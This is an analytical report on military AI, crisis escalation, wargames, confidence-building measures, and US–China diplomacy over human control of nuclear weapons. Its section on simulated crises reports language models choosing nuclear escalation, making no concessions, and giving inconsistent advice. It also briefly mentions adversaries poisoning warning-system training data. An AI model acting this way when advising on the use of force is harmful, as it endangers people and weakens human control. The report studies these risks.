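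A government might welcome some loss of control. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that one does not completely control, so that the other side gives way to end the risk. He imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that might start a war on any given day, which its owner could not switch off. An autonomous weapon on its most permissive setting is somewhat like this box. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

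In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling observed that a warning system may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking aircraft, and that for a given budget, reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. A false alarm matters more in a crisis, when leaders already think an attack is more likely. Suppose that warning software detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of days without one. On a day when the chance of an attack is one in a thousand, an alarm raises it to only about 9%. In a severe crisis, when leaders already put the chance at 5%, the same alarm raises it to about 84%. That is still below the threshold for two states with secure forces, but more than three times the threshold for two states that can find each other's missiles.

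AI could reduce these errors, which is one of the main ways it could steady a crisis. If it cut false alarms tenfold, leaders would have better reason to believe an alarm, since on the ordinary day described above there would now be about a 50% chance that it signaled a real attack. That improvement is worth having, but leaders would still need to check alarms by other means. An enemy might also cause or suppress an alarm by corrupting the software's training data, a danger that many of RAND's experts raised even about very capable systems.

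Better information can calm governments in other ways. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2023) argues that writers on inadvertent war tend to neglect this. Software that sorts satellite images in one minute instead of ten gives leaders nine more minutes, which helps if they use the time to think. If the images show that the other side's bombers are still on the ground, p falls. AI that helps mobile missiles avoid detection raises the enemy's F, which raises everyone's threshold. But a sensor that reassures its owner may alarm the country it watches, particularly if the sensor can also find targets.

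### Wargames with human players

Nobody can run a real crisis twice, so researchers have turned to games. RAND held an early one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It imagined a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies had all deployed autonomous systems in large numbers. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article recounts the moves:

1. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system. American and Japanese warships then held exercises with their missile defences on fully autonomous settings, and China only watched.
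2. On its AI's advice, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
3. China moved to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt submarines, China shot down uncrewed ones.
4. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board, causing the first deaths.
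5. China fired missiles at both fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, and the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but two other causes are easier to see in this sequence. The Americans misread a move that a machine had suggested, and China seems to have treated uncrewed ships and aircraft as things it could destroy without much risk. RAND judged that China's combination in the game, machine decisions with people in the line of fire, was the most dangerous. The American and Japanese combination of human decisions and mostly uncrewed forces was less likely to lead to escalation but left the initiative to China.

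Players in RAND's game also changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve, much as Schelling's theory of brinkmanship would suggest. The game is now dated because it predates the use of large language models in armed forces. With one scenario and one group of players, it could produce ideas about escalation but not measure how often escalation happens.

In its 2023 games, CSIS asked 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, to lead an imaginary country whose ally was under pressure from a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups that differed only in whether they knew how capable the rival's AI was. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ to a statistically significant degree, and more than 60% of the players in each group combined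 several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures. CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

That conclusion is too broad for the experiment's design. With 29 players, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested how people act when they know more or less about a rival's AI, not what happens when AI misreads a signal or acts on its own. The players' discussions were more informative. Those who did not know the rival's capabilities made more diplomatic overtures to it. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft but worried that the rival's automated warning system might mistake them for preparations to attack.

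### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also had AI play the leaders in simulated conflicts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most language models escalated conflicts between invented countries, in rare cases as far as nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a US–China scenario.

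The best-known later study is by Payne, of King's College London. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

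| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions, while Gemini's was deliberate. No model used any of the eight actions that involved concessions, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent back down only 25% of the time. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so a test without a deadline would have made it look far safer than it was.

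In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubt that the models cause escalation. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and the players found ways to avoid war, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when the researchers gave that country the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each version only a few times, and they cannot say which difference from Payne's games mattered. They also cite Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations, but in his paper 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts.

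Unlike Payne, Jensen and colleagues asked many short questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States.

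Part of the gap between these results and Payne's comes from the length of his games. They averaged about 16 turns, and a player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of such games. That is still far below Payne's 64–86%, so the rest of the gap must come from the design of the games, the choice of models, or escalation as each side responds to the other. The language a model reasons in can also affect the result. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, built a game in which launching was always the winning move and varied only the language. As Jensen and colleagues report, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

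These numbers do not estimate how likely AI is to start a war. The models played heads of government, whereas armed forces are more likely to use them as advisers. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions for comparison, and because two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, nobody can check a simulation of one against history. Running the same model a thousand times does not help, because any bias will affect every run. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened, which suggests that a model may sometimes repeat history instead of reasoning about the state of the game.

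The games are much better at exposing faults in a possible adviser. When Jensen and colleagues put an escalation question to the same model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in at least one answer and something milder in at least one other. A staff officer who consulted such a model once in a crisis could not know which kind of answer it had given. League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, with and without a set goal and a fixed list of moves, to find out what causes the escalation. Those runs would cost little, but finding out how a president or a general would weigh the model's advice will take experiments with people.

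## Confidence-building measures and declarations of responsible use

If two navies' uncrewed boats might fire on each other by accident, the navies could tell each other beforehand how the boats will behave. In Schelling's terms, this kind of confidence-building measure can lower a government's estimate of the chance that its rival is about to attack, but it does not change what either side would gain by striking first.

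### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate, so an explanation for a stray aircraft might have arrived too late. In June 1963, less than a year later, the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. Each government had to keep its end working continuously and pass messages promptly to its leader. The link carried text rather than speech so that translators could be exact. The idea of a US–China channel for AI incidents comes from this link.

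A hotline helps only if the sender wants to explain its actions and the receiver has some reason to believe it. Both conditions held in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, during their war with Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The United States sent aircraft towards the ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, in case Soviet commanders thought America was entering the war, though nobody knows what they would have done without the message.

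In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft shadowed each other, cut across each other's paths and pointed weapons in mock attacks. The danger came from captains rather than national leaders, because the captain of a target ship could not be sure that an attack was a mock one. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the two navies promised to keep their ships clear of each other, to stop aiming guns and missile launchers at each other's vessels, and to signal when submarines were exercising nearby. Their officers also met regularly to review incidents.

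US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents at sea had become much rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 study by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington research institute CNAS, refers more cautiously to the "perceived success" of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The caution is justified, because relations between the two countries were already improving when they signed it. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, which suggests that the agreement could prevent accidents but not a confrontation that one side wanted.

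Later measures have a mixed record. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but Horowitz and Scharre note that incidents continued. Several agreements between India and China about their disputed border did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020. But the soldiers generally fought without firearms, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 required, and this probably limited the deaths. That they did so even in deadly fighting is fairly strong evidence that their habits had changed.

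### What Horowitz and Scharre proposed

Human crews can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" because they know roughly what their commander wants and can adjust when something unexpected happens. An autonomous boat follows its program even when the program no longer suits the situation, and a rival that sees it do something alarming cannot tell whether anyone intended it. Horowitz and Scharre therefore proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, with rules for how such machines behave when they meet foreign forces.

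The agreement would govern only outward behaviour. The best rules would be ones that a state harms itself by breaking. For example, an army that kills soldiers who surrender gives the enemy a reason to fight to the end. Rules tend to fail when they endanger the side that follows them. Before the First World War, the law on capturing merchant ships was written for attackers on the surface. Submarines that surfaced to comply exposed themselves to gunfire, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

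States could also mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal, so that a rival would know whether a pilot or a program was making the decisions. Such markings are easy to fake, since any navy can fit any boat with a light that means "autonomous", whereas a fighter pilot who tips a wing to display missiles is showing real weapons. The marking is therefore useful only if both sides gain from honesty. It is also hard to say what the light should mean on a drone that switches between a pilot and its own software several times in a flight. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal the other side trusts but misunderstands could be worse than no signal.

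Advance notice is an older technique. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American governments agreed to announce large military manoeuvres at least three weeks ahead. Horowitz and Scharre propose that states share information about deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas, with a military channel for questions. States could also give notice of exercises involving these systems. A notice giving the date, area and number of drones would let a rival's officers dismiss the kind of false alarm that players in the CSIS wargame feared. It would not help much against a government that used an announced exercise as cover, as governments occasionally have.

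The proposals on testing are meant to counter the rush to field systems before they are ready. Governments could publish how they test military AI but withhold the results, much as the United States describes its legal reviews of weapons without releasing them. They could also agree on common testing standards. But a rival that learns to test better will field better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre leave each state to judge whether an enemy's reliable system is worse than an unreliable one. The answer probably differs between peace and war. A country whose coastguard meets foreign drones every week has good reason to want those drones to work properly, but much less reason during a war.

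Finally, states could close some areas to autonomous systems, such as a demilitarised zone, an airline route or waters that two countries claim. The places where an accident would be most dangerous are also the hardest to close, because a government that keeps its drones out may seem to be giving up its claim. Horowitz and Scharre think closure is most practical where both sides already acknowledge the dispute and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart.

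### Two uncrewed boats

Suppose the two boats from the earlier chance encounter start three kilometres apart, with the gap closing at 20 metres a second. Boat A opens fire when jammed, and boat B jams anything within a kilometre.

Suppose instead that the two navies have agreed on four rules. Each uncrewed boat broadcasts its nationality and the fact that software is steering it. Boats keep two kilometres apart. No boat jams or shoots unless another has fired on it, a version of what Horowitz and Scharre call a "shoot-second posture". Each headquarters announces deployments and staffs a telephone line at all hours.

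| Distance | Time | Without an agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 0 seconds | A detects an unknown vessel and heads for it | A receives B's broadcast and identifies it |
| 2 km | 50 seconds | A keeps going | A turns away |
| 1 km | 100 seconds | B jams A; A opens fire | The boats never come this close |

Without the agreement, the officers ashore learn of the encounter when one of them loses a boat. Neither knows whether the other side ordered the attack, and more boats running the same software may be nearby.

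The rules also give some protection when equipment fails. If a faulty compass brings A to within 900 metres, B may not jam A, because A has not fired. B alerts its headquarters, and an officer there telephones A's navy, which orders A back over a radio link that still works because B did not jam it.

The agreement keeps a close approach from starting a fight by accident, but a false report of an attack still could. If A's sensors mistook a blow from floating debris for gunfire, A would be free to shoot, and B to shoot back. Each navy must also accept that it may lose a boat before it can respond, which is easier when nobody is on board. But a rival might exploit a shoot-second rule by attacking uncrewed craft, as China's players did in RAND's wargame.

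A state can begin building confidence without a partner. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that it could announce that its autonomous ships will fire back if fired upon. Other states that want to avoid a clash would have good reason to adopt the same rule, just as drivers who want to avoid a crash keep to the same side of the road.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

Governments have put most of their effort into broader statements about how armed forces should adopt AI. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) says that the declaration contains "ten concrete measures" and that the United States began work on implementing it with 45 other states that November.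 Later that month, the number of endorsers had reached 47, according to ASDNews' *US Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* (2023).

Governments that endorse the US-written declaration commit to reviewing whether their military AI complies with the law and to having senior officials oversee its most consequential uses. They should train its operators, test it for its defined purposes, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. China and Russia were not among the first endorsers, according to DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*, which suggests that the declaration's American authorship may have put them off more than its content.

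It is difficult to tell whether the declaration has changed what any army does, because its measures concern internal procedures that outsiders rarely see. The United States had little to change, since the Pentagon had already adopted principles in early 2020 requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In September 2026, diplomats in Geneva removed "reliable" and "traceable" from the draft elements on autonomous weapons. A government may object to words in a text that could become law even if it accepts them as its own policy.

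### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies and researchers. Each summit has produced a voluntary document, but the two strongest military powers, the United States and China, have stopped endorsing them.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
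| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The figures for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers at RSIS, a Singapore institute. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, gives a higher figure for the first summit, at more than 60. The call to action urged governments to prioritise responsible development and use. The Seoul blueprint went further and, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, set out principles on international law, human control and accountability.

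The A Coruña text is the most practical of the three. In it, REAIM invites states to assess a system's risks before deploying it, keep records that investigators can follow afterwards, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and appoint someone such as a chief responsible AI officer. Its passage on confidence-building is much weaker than what Horowitz and Scharre proposed five years earlier. States may exchange policies and methods of legal review, hold joint seminars and table-top exercises, explore visits to one another's centres of excellence, and "consider" arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The passage includes no rules for how boats A and B should act. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, records that participants also discussed an unofficial US–China dialogue between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution as an example of good practice.

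Of the 85 states that came to A Coruña, 35 endorsed the declaration on the day. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 endorsers three weeks later, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45. The 45 include Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, and Ukraine, which uses AI-guided drones in war. Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

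The text also left out three of the five main recommendations of an expert commission that the first summit had set up. These were a binding agreement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts. RSIS attributes the first omission to the nuclear-armed states and the others to the cost of running new institutions. The summit ended without naming a host for a fourth summit.

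### The General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea have also taken military AI to the UN. Their first resolution won 165 votes in committee in November 2024, including the United States' vote (Bos, 2024, *UN Backs Artificial Intelligence For Army*). The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, which the Geneva talks already covered. Only 31 states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, infer that governments have less developed positions on military AI in general than on autonomous weapons.

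In his June 2025 report, Guterres called for a dedicated UN process on military AI and encouraged states to develop confidence-building measures in their own regions. The second resolution, which passed that December by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, arranged only three days of talks. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. Explaining its change of vote, the United States said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

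At the talks, held in Geneva in June 2026, participants considered options including a legal ban on AI in targeting, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but agreed on none of them. Russia adamantly opposed binding measures, Klare reports, though most participants wanted further consultations. India took part and said that accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. According to a later assessment, GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the scattered initiatives could be merged into one permanent forum, but the great powers' reluctance would make this difficult. The UN adopted the Dutch and South Korean resolution for a third year in autumn 2026, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026).

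These resolutions commission reports and meetings, so they could hardly have changed military practice yet. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, in strikes on Iran between February and April 2026. Neither the resolutions nor the Political Declaration prohibited this use. The campaign began in the same month as the A Coruña summit and ended two months before the Geneva talks.

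### Covering decision-support systems

The declarations cover software like Maven, which the Geneva text on autonomous weapons leaves out. The Political Declaration concerns military AI in general, and its working definition of AI includes machines that generate recommendations. Its measures on testing, training and oversight therefore apply to a program that ranks buildings for an air force to bomb. At A Coruña, governments agreed that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement".

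The same paragraph of the A Coruña text does not specify how much human involvement is needed, only that it should be "appropriate" to the operational context, the function, the technology, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. Mentioning fatigue is useful because a tired officer is likely to approve whatever the system recommends. But the text sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require the officer to look at any evidence beyond the recommendation.

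Vague wording has also let governments with different aims endorse the same document. The opening paragraph of the A Coruña text mentions protecting civilians, complying with the laws of war, miscalculation and escalation, so governments that want a ban on autonomous weapons and those that mainly fear an accidental war can both endorse it. Neither group has to give up a weapon or agree with a particular rival on how their forces will behave. This explains why so many states endorsed the texts so quickly, and why it is hard to name anything an endorser must now do differently in a crisis.

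### Whether voluntary measures are worth having

Human rights experts and academics made the main objection as soon as the first summit ended, pointing out that the call to action was not binding and did not deal with AI-guided drones. A government can endorse "responsible use", take credit for doing so and still buy whatever it likes. The phrase also treats military adoption of AI as settled. The campaign group Privacy International argued at the June talks that human rights law already binds states in how they develop and use military AI, in peace and in war. Its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for a binding treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and strictly regulate the rest.

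Horowitz and Scharre concede that a state whose conduct plainly conflicts with its principles can discredit those principles as well as itself, especially if other governments say nothing. They add that a vague code of conduct may use up the political energy that a more specific agreement would need.

There is less evidence that voluntary texts weaken the demand for a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Pakistan and Panama evidently saw the two as compatible, since they all endorsed the A Coruña document in 2026 and helped lead the push in Geneva for a binding protocol the same year.

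Defenders of voluntary measures can point to their speed. The Political Declaration had 47 endorsers nine months after its launch, whereas governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a binding rule. Their other argument, that voluntary texts bring in the military powers that resist treaties, is much weaker than it was in 2023. Washington and Beijing endorsed the voluntary text in The Hague that year, but neither endorsed the later one in A Coruña, which was also voluntary.

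The remaining claim is that such texts create expectations. An official who wants more testing can cite a declaration that her own minister endorsed, and allies can ask how a government is carrying it out. Both effects are plausible, but they depend on officials whom outsiders seldom hear from. Expectations between rivals seem to require more exact commitments. Indian and Chinese soldiers knew what it meant not to use firearms, and each side could see whether the other complied. A navy that jammed a marked boat at 900 metres would break a rule just as visibly. A requirement for "appropriate" human involvement is so vague that an army that gives its officers twenty seconds for each target can still claim to meet it.

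## United States–China talks and human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their promise is more specific than a call for "appropriate" human involvement, because it concerns a single decision that very few people in any country can make. But it still allows AI to be used in most of the work that leads up to that decision.

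### Where AI can enter nuclear command

Using nuclear weapons involves a series of tasks, and software can take part in all of them. For warning, infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, radars track objects in flight, and a program could help tell missiles from sunlight, fires and space launches. Analysts combine the warning with other intelligence, such as whether the rival's submarines have left port, to judge what the rival is doing. Planners match weapons to targets and prepare options for the leader. If the leader orders an attack, a communications network must deliver the order to the crews and authenticate it, and the crews must launch the weapons.

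In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi's later promise covers the decision itself.

| Stage | What AI might do | Biden–Xi promise | US, British and French promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Classify a heat signal as a missile | Not covered | Covered if critical |
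| Analysis | Estimate whether an attack is under way | Not covered | Covered if critical |
| Planning | Draw up and rank the options | Not covered | Covered if critical |
| Decision | Order an attack | Covered | Covered |
| Communications | Route the order and confirm that it is genuine | Unclear | Covered if critical |
| Launch | Fire the missiles | A person must have decided first | Covered |

The broader version still lets each government decide which actions are critical. It also allows AI in those actions, as long as people stay involved and in control.

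People who argue for human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

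Petrov could doubt the satellites because he had other evidence. In the invented example given earlier, an alarm from warning software raised the chance of an attack in a severe crisis from 5% to 84%. Suppose the duty officer also had a second sensor that was equally reliable and whose errors were independent of the first's. The chance would rise to 99.8% if that sensor also reported an attack and fall back to 5% if it showed nothing.

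The officer's check is therefore very valuable, but only while the two sensors stay separate. The United States has long sought confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. If one AI program merged their data and gave the officer a single estimate, she would have nothing to check it against. She might also trust it more than she would have trusted either sensor. The United States would still be keeping the Biden–Xi promise even if the president acted on a false alarm from a machine, because the president would have made the final decision.

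The two countries' armed forces have reasons to want faster warning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders make nuclear decisions but must never make those decisions for them. The Pentagon has reported that China is developing an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let it fire back before incoming missiles land. Launching that early depends heavily on sensors being right, whereas a country that waits to absorb an attack before retaliating does not need to act on a warning it cannot confirm.

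### From China's 2021 paper to the Biden–Xi statement

In a December 2021 position paper on regulating military AI, China warned that AI could bring "escalation of conflicts" and damage the global strategic balance (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). China also urged governments to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", but the position paper did not specify which tasks in nuclear command should stay with people.

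Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Less than two weeks earlier, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, had publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement. The American side raised what it called misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The United States regarded those restrictions as necessary for its security.

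Biden and Xi made the nuclear promise six months later, when they met in Lima on 16 November. According to the American readout (a government's published summary of a meeting), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout included the same point. The American readout also included a statement that the two countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, wording from China's 2021 paper.

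CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes the promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons as the result of "a year of grinding diplomacy". That was a lot of effort for a one-sentence promise, especially since neither government was known to want a machine to make this decision. But China had never joined such a statement before, and the promise gave officials on both sides agreed wording to start from. They had little time to use it, because Biden left office two months later.

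### The summits in Beijing and Washington

Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth, and CNAS reported the following spring that no further talks had taken place. For Trump's visit to Beijing, CNAS proposed that experts from both governments work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and that the talks also cover conventional weapons. Officials could then ask what each side would do if, for example, an AI system attacked the wrong computer network or one country's drone ship collided with another's.

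Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 promoted what the two governments called "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. "Strategic stability" is used much more loosely here than in nuclear strategy. Xi has used the phrase for a relationship that includes trade, drug smuggling, illegal migration and online fraud, so agreeing to build such a relationship does not commit either side to anything about nuclear forces.

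The contacts became more specific in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The Americans proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. According to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the AI discussions were part of trade consultations. At a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi then approved a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

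Each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
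| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference in names reflects an American policy. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything, but the Trump administration now officially uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, because Trump dislikes the older name. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government did not use it in its own text.

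If both governments mean all AI, the two names make no practical difference. But they could matter after an accident, because a government that did not want to report a faulty targeting program could argue that the channel was meant only for the most advanced systems. The American wording would give that argument some support.

China's separate account of the leaders' conversation was broader. Lonergan quotes its statement that "AI must be kept under human control", whereas Biden and Xi had referred specifically to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 wording has no obvious limit, and so gives officials no guidance about any particular use of AI.

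The same summit produced a military measure that could matter more to ships and aircraft than the AI channel, which grew out of trade talks. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, China's Foreign Ministry said the two governments would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, but it gave few details. If two uncrewed boats collided, officers would probably need that military link.

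### What the governments said about Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to compare, at the next summit, how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump approved the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

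Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The claim that they reached an understanding on military decisions comes from Bessent's CNBC interview the next day. Reuters quoted him describing it in three ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

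These versions differ on whether a drone that loses its radio link may choose and attack a tank by itself. The first would forbid the attack unless a person helped choose the target. The other two would probably allow it, since one drone hitting one tank is not a major operation. The first would also conflict with Pentagon policy, which permits autonomous weapons after a senior review, so Bessent probably meant one of the narrower versions. All three would rule out an AI starting a nuclear war by itself, but an officer who approved a machine's plan in a few seconds would still count as "involved".

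Beijing's account of the meeting does not confirm this understanding. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own view, whereas it describes an action plan for the overall relationship as agreed. It does not mention military decisions. A second English version from Xinhua says "security risks" instead of "safety risks", but the difference may come only from translation, because Chinese uses the same word for both.

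Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. He said that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Beijing's account does not show what China promised in Shenzhen, though Xi may well have accepted what Bessent described and preferred to keep it out of the Chinese text. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

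It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent saying on 10 November that the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as expected. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit mentions no separate session. The dialogue may have consisted only of the leaders' conversation, or officials may have met without announcing it.

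### Confidence-building or arms control?

Lonergan, who studies international security, argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They do not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance of AI power between the two, and they include no enforcement or verification.

If arms control means restraint, the dialogue and the channel between the United States and China don't qualify. Schelling and Halperin would have called them arms control, because they counted any military cooperation between enemies that made war less likely. The promise on nuclear weapons is harder to classify. A government that says it will never let a machine order a nuclear attack has accepted a limit on its own military conduct, so the promise is a very modest form of arms control, although nobody can verify it.

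The lack of verification matters less for this promise than for most. No leader gains from letting a machine start a nuclear war, so each government has its own reasons to comply. Biden and Xi could agree on human control of the final decision partly because neither had to give anything up. Extending the promise to warning and analysis would raise the usual difficulties of arms control. A government that automates those stages may save minutes when it has very few, and its rival could not discover how far it had gone without seeing some of that government's most secret software.

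Even without inspections, the experts whom CNAS wants to involve could ask each other whether a duty officer sees the original sensor data or only the program's conclusion, and whether two separate sensors must still agree. Neither side could check the answers, but preparing them would force each government to decide what it means by human control. An answer might also reassure the other side if it matched what intelligence agencies already knew.

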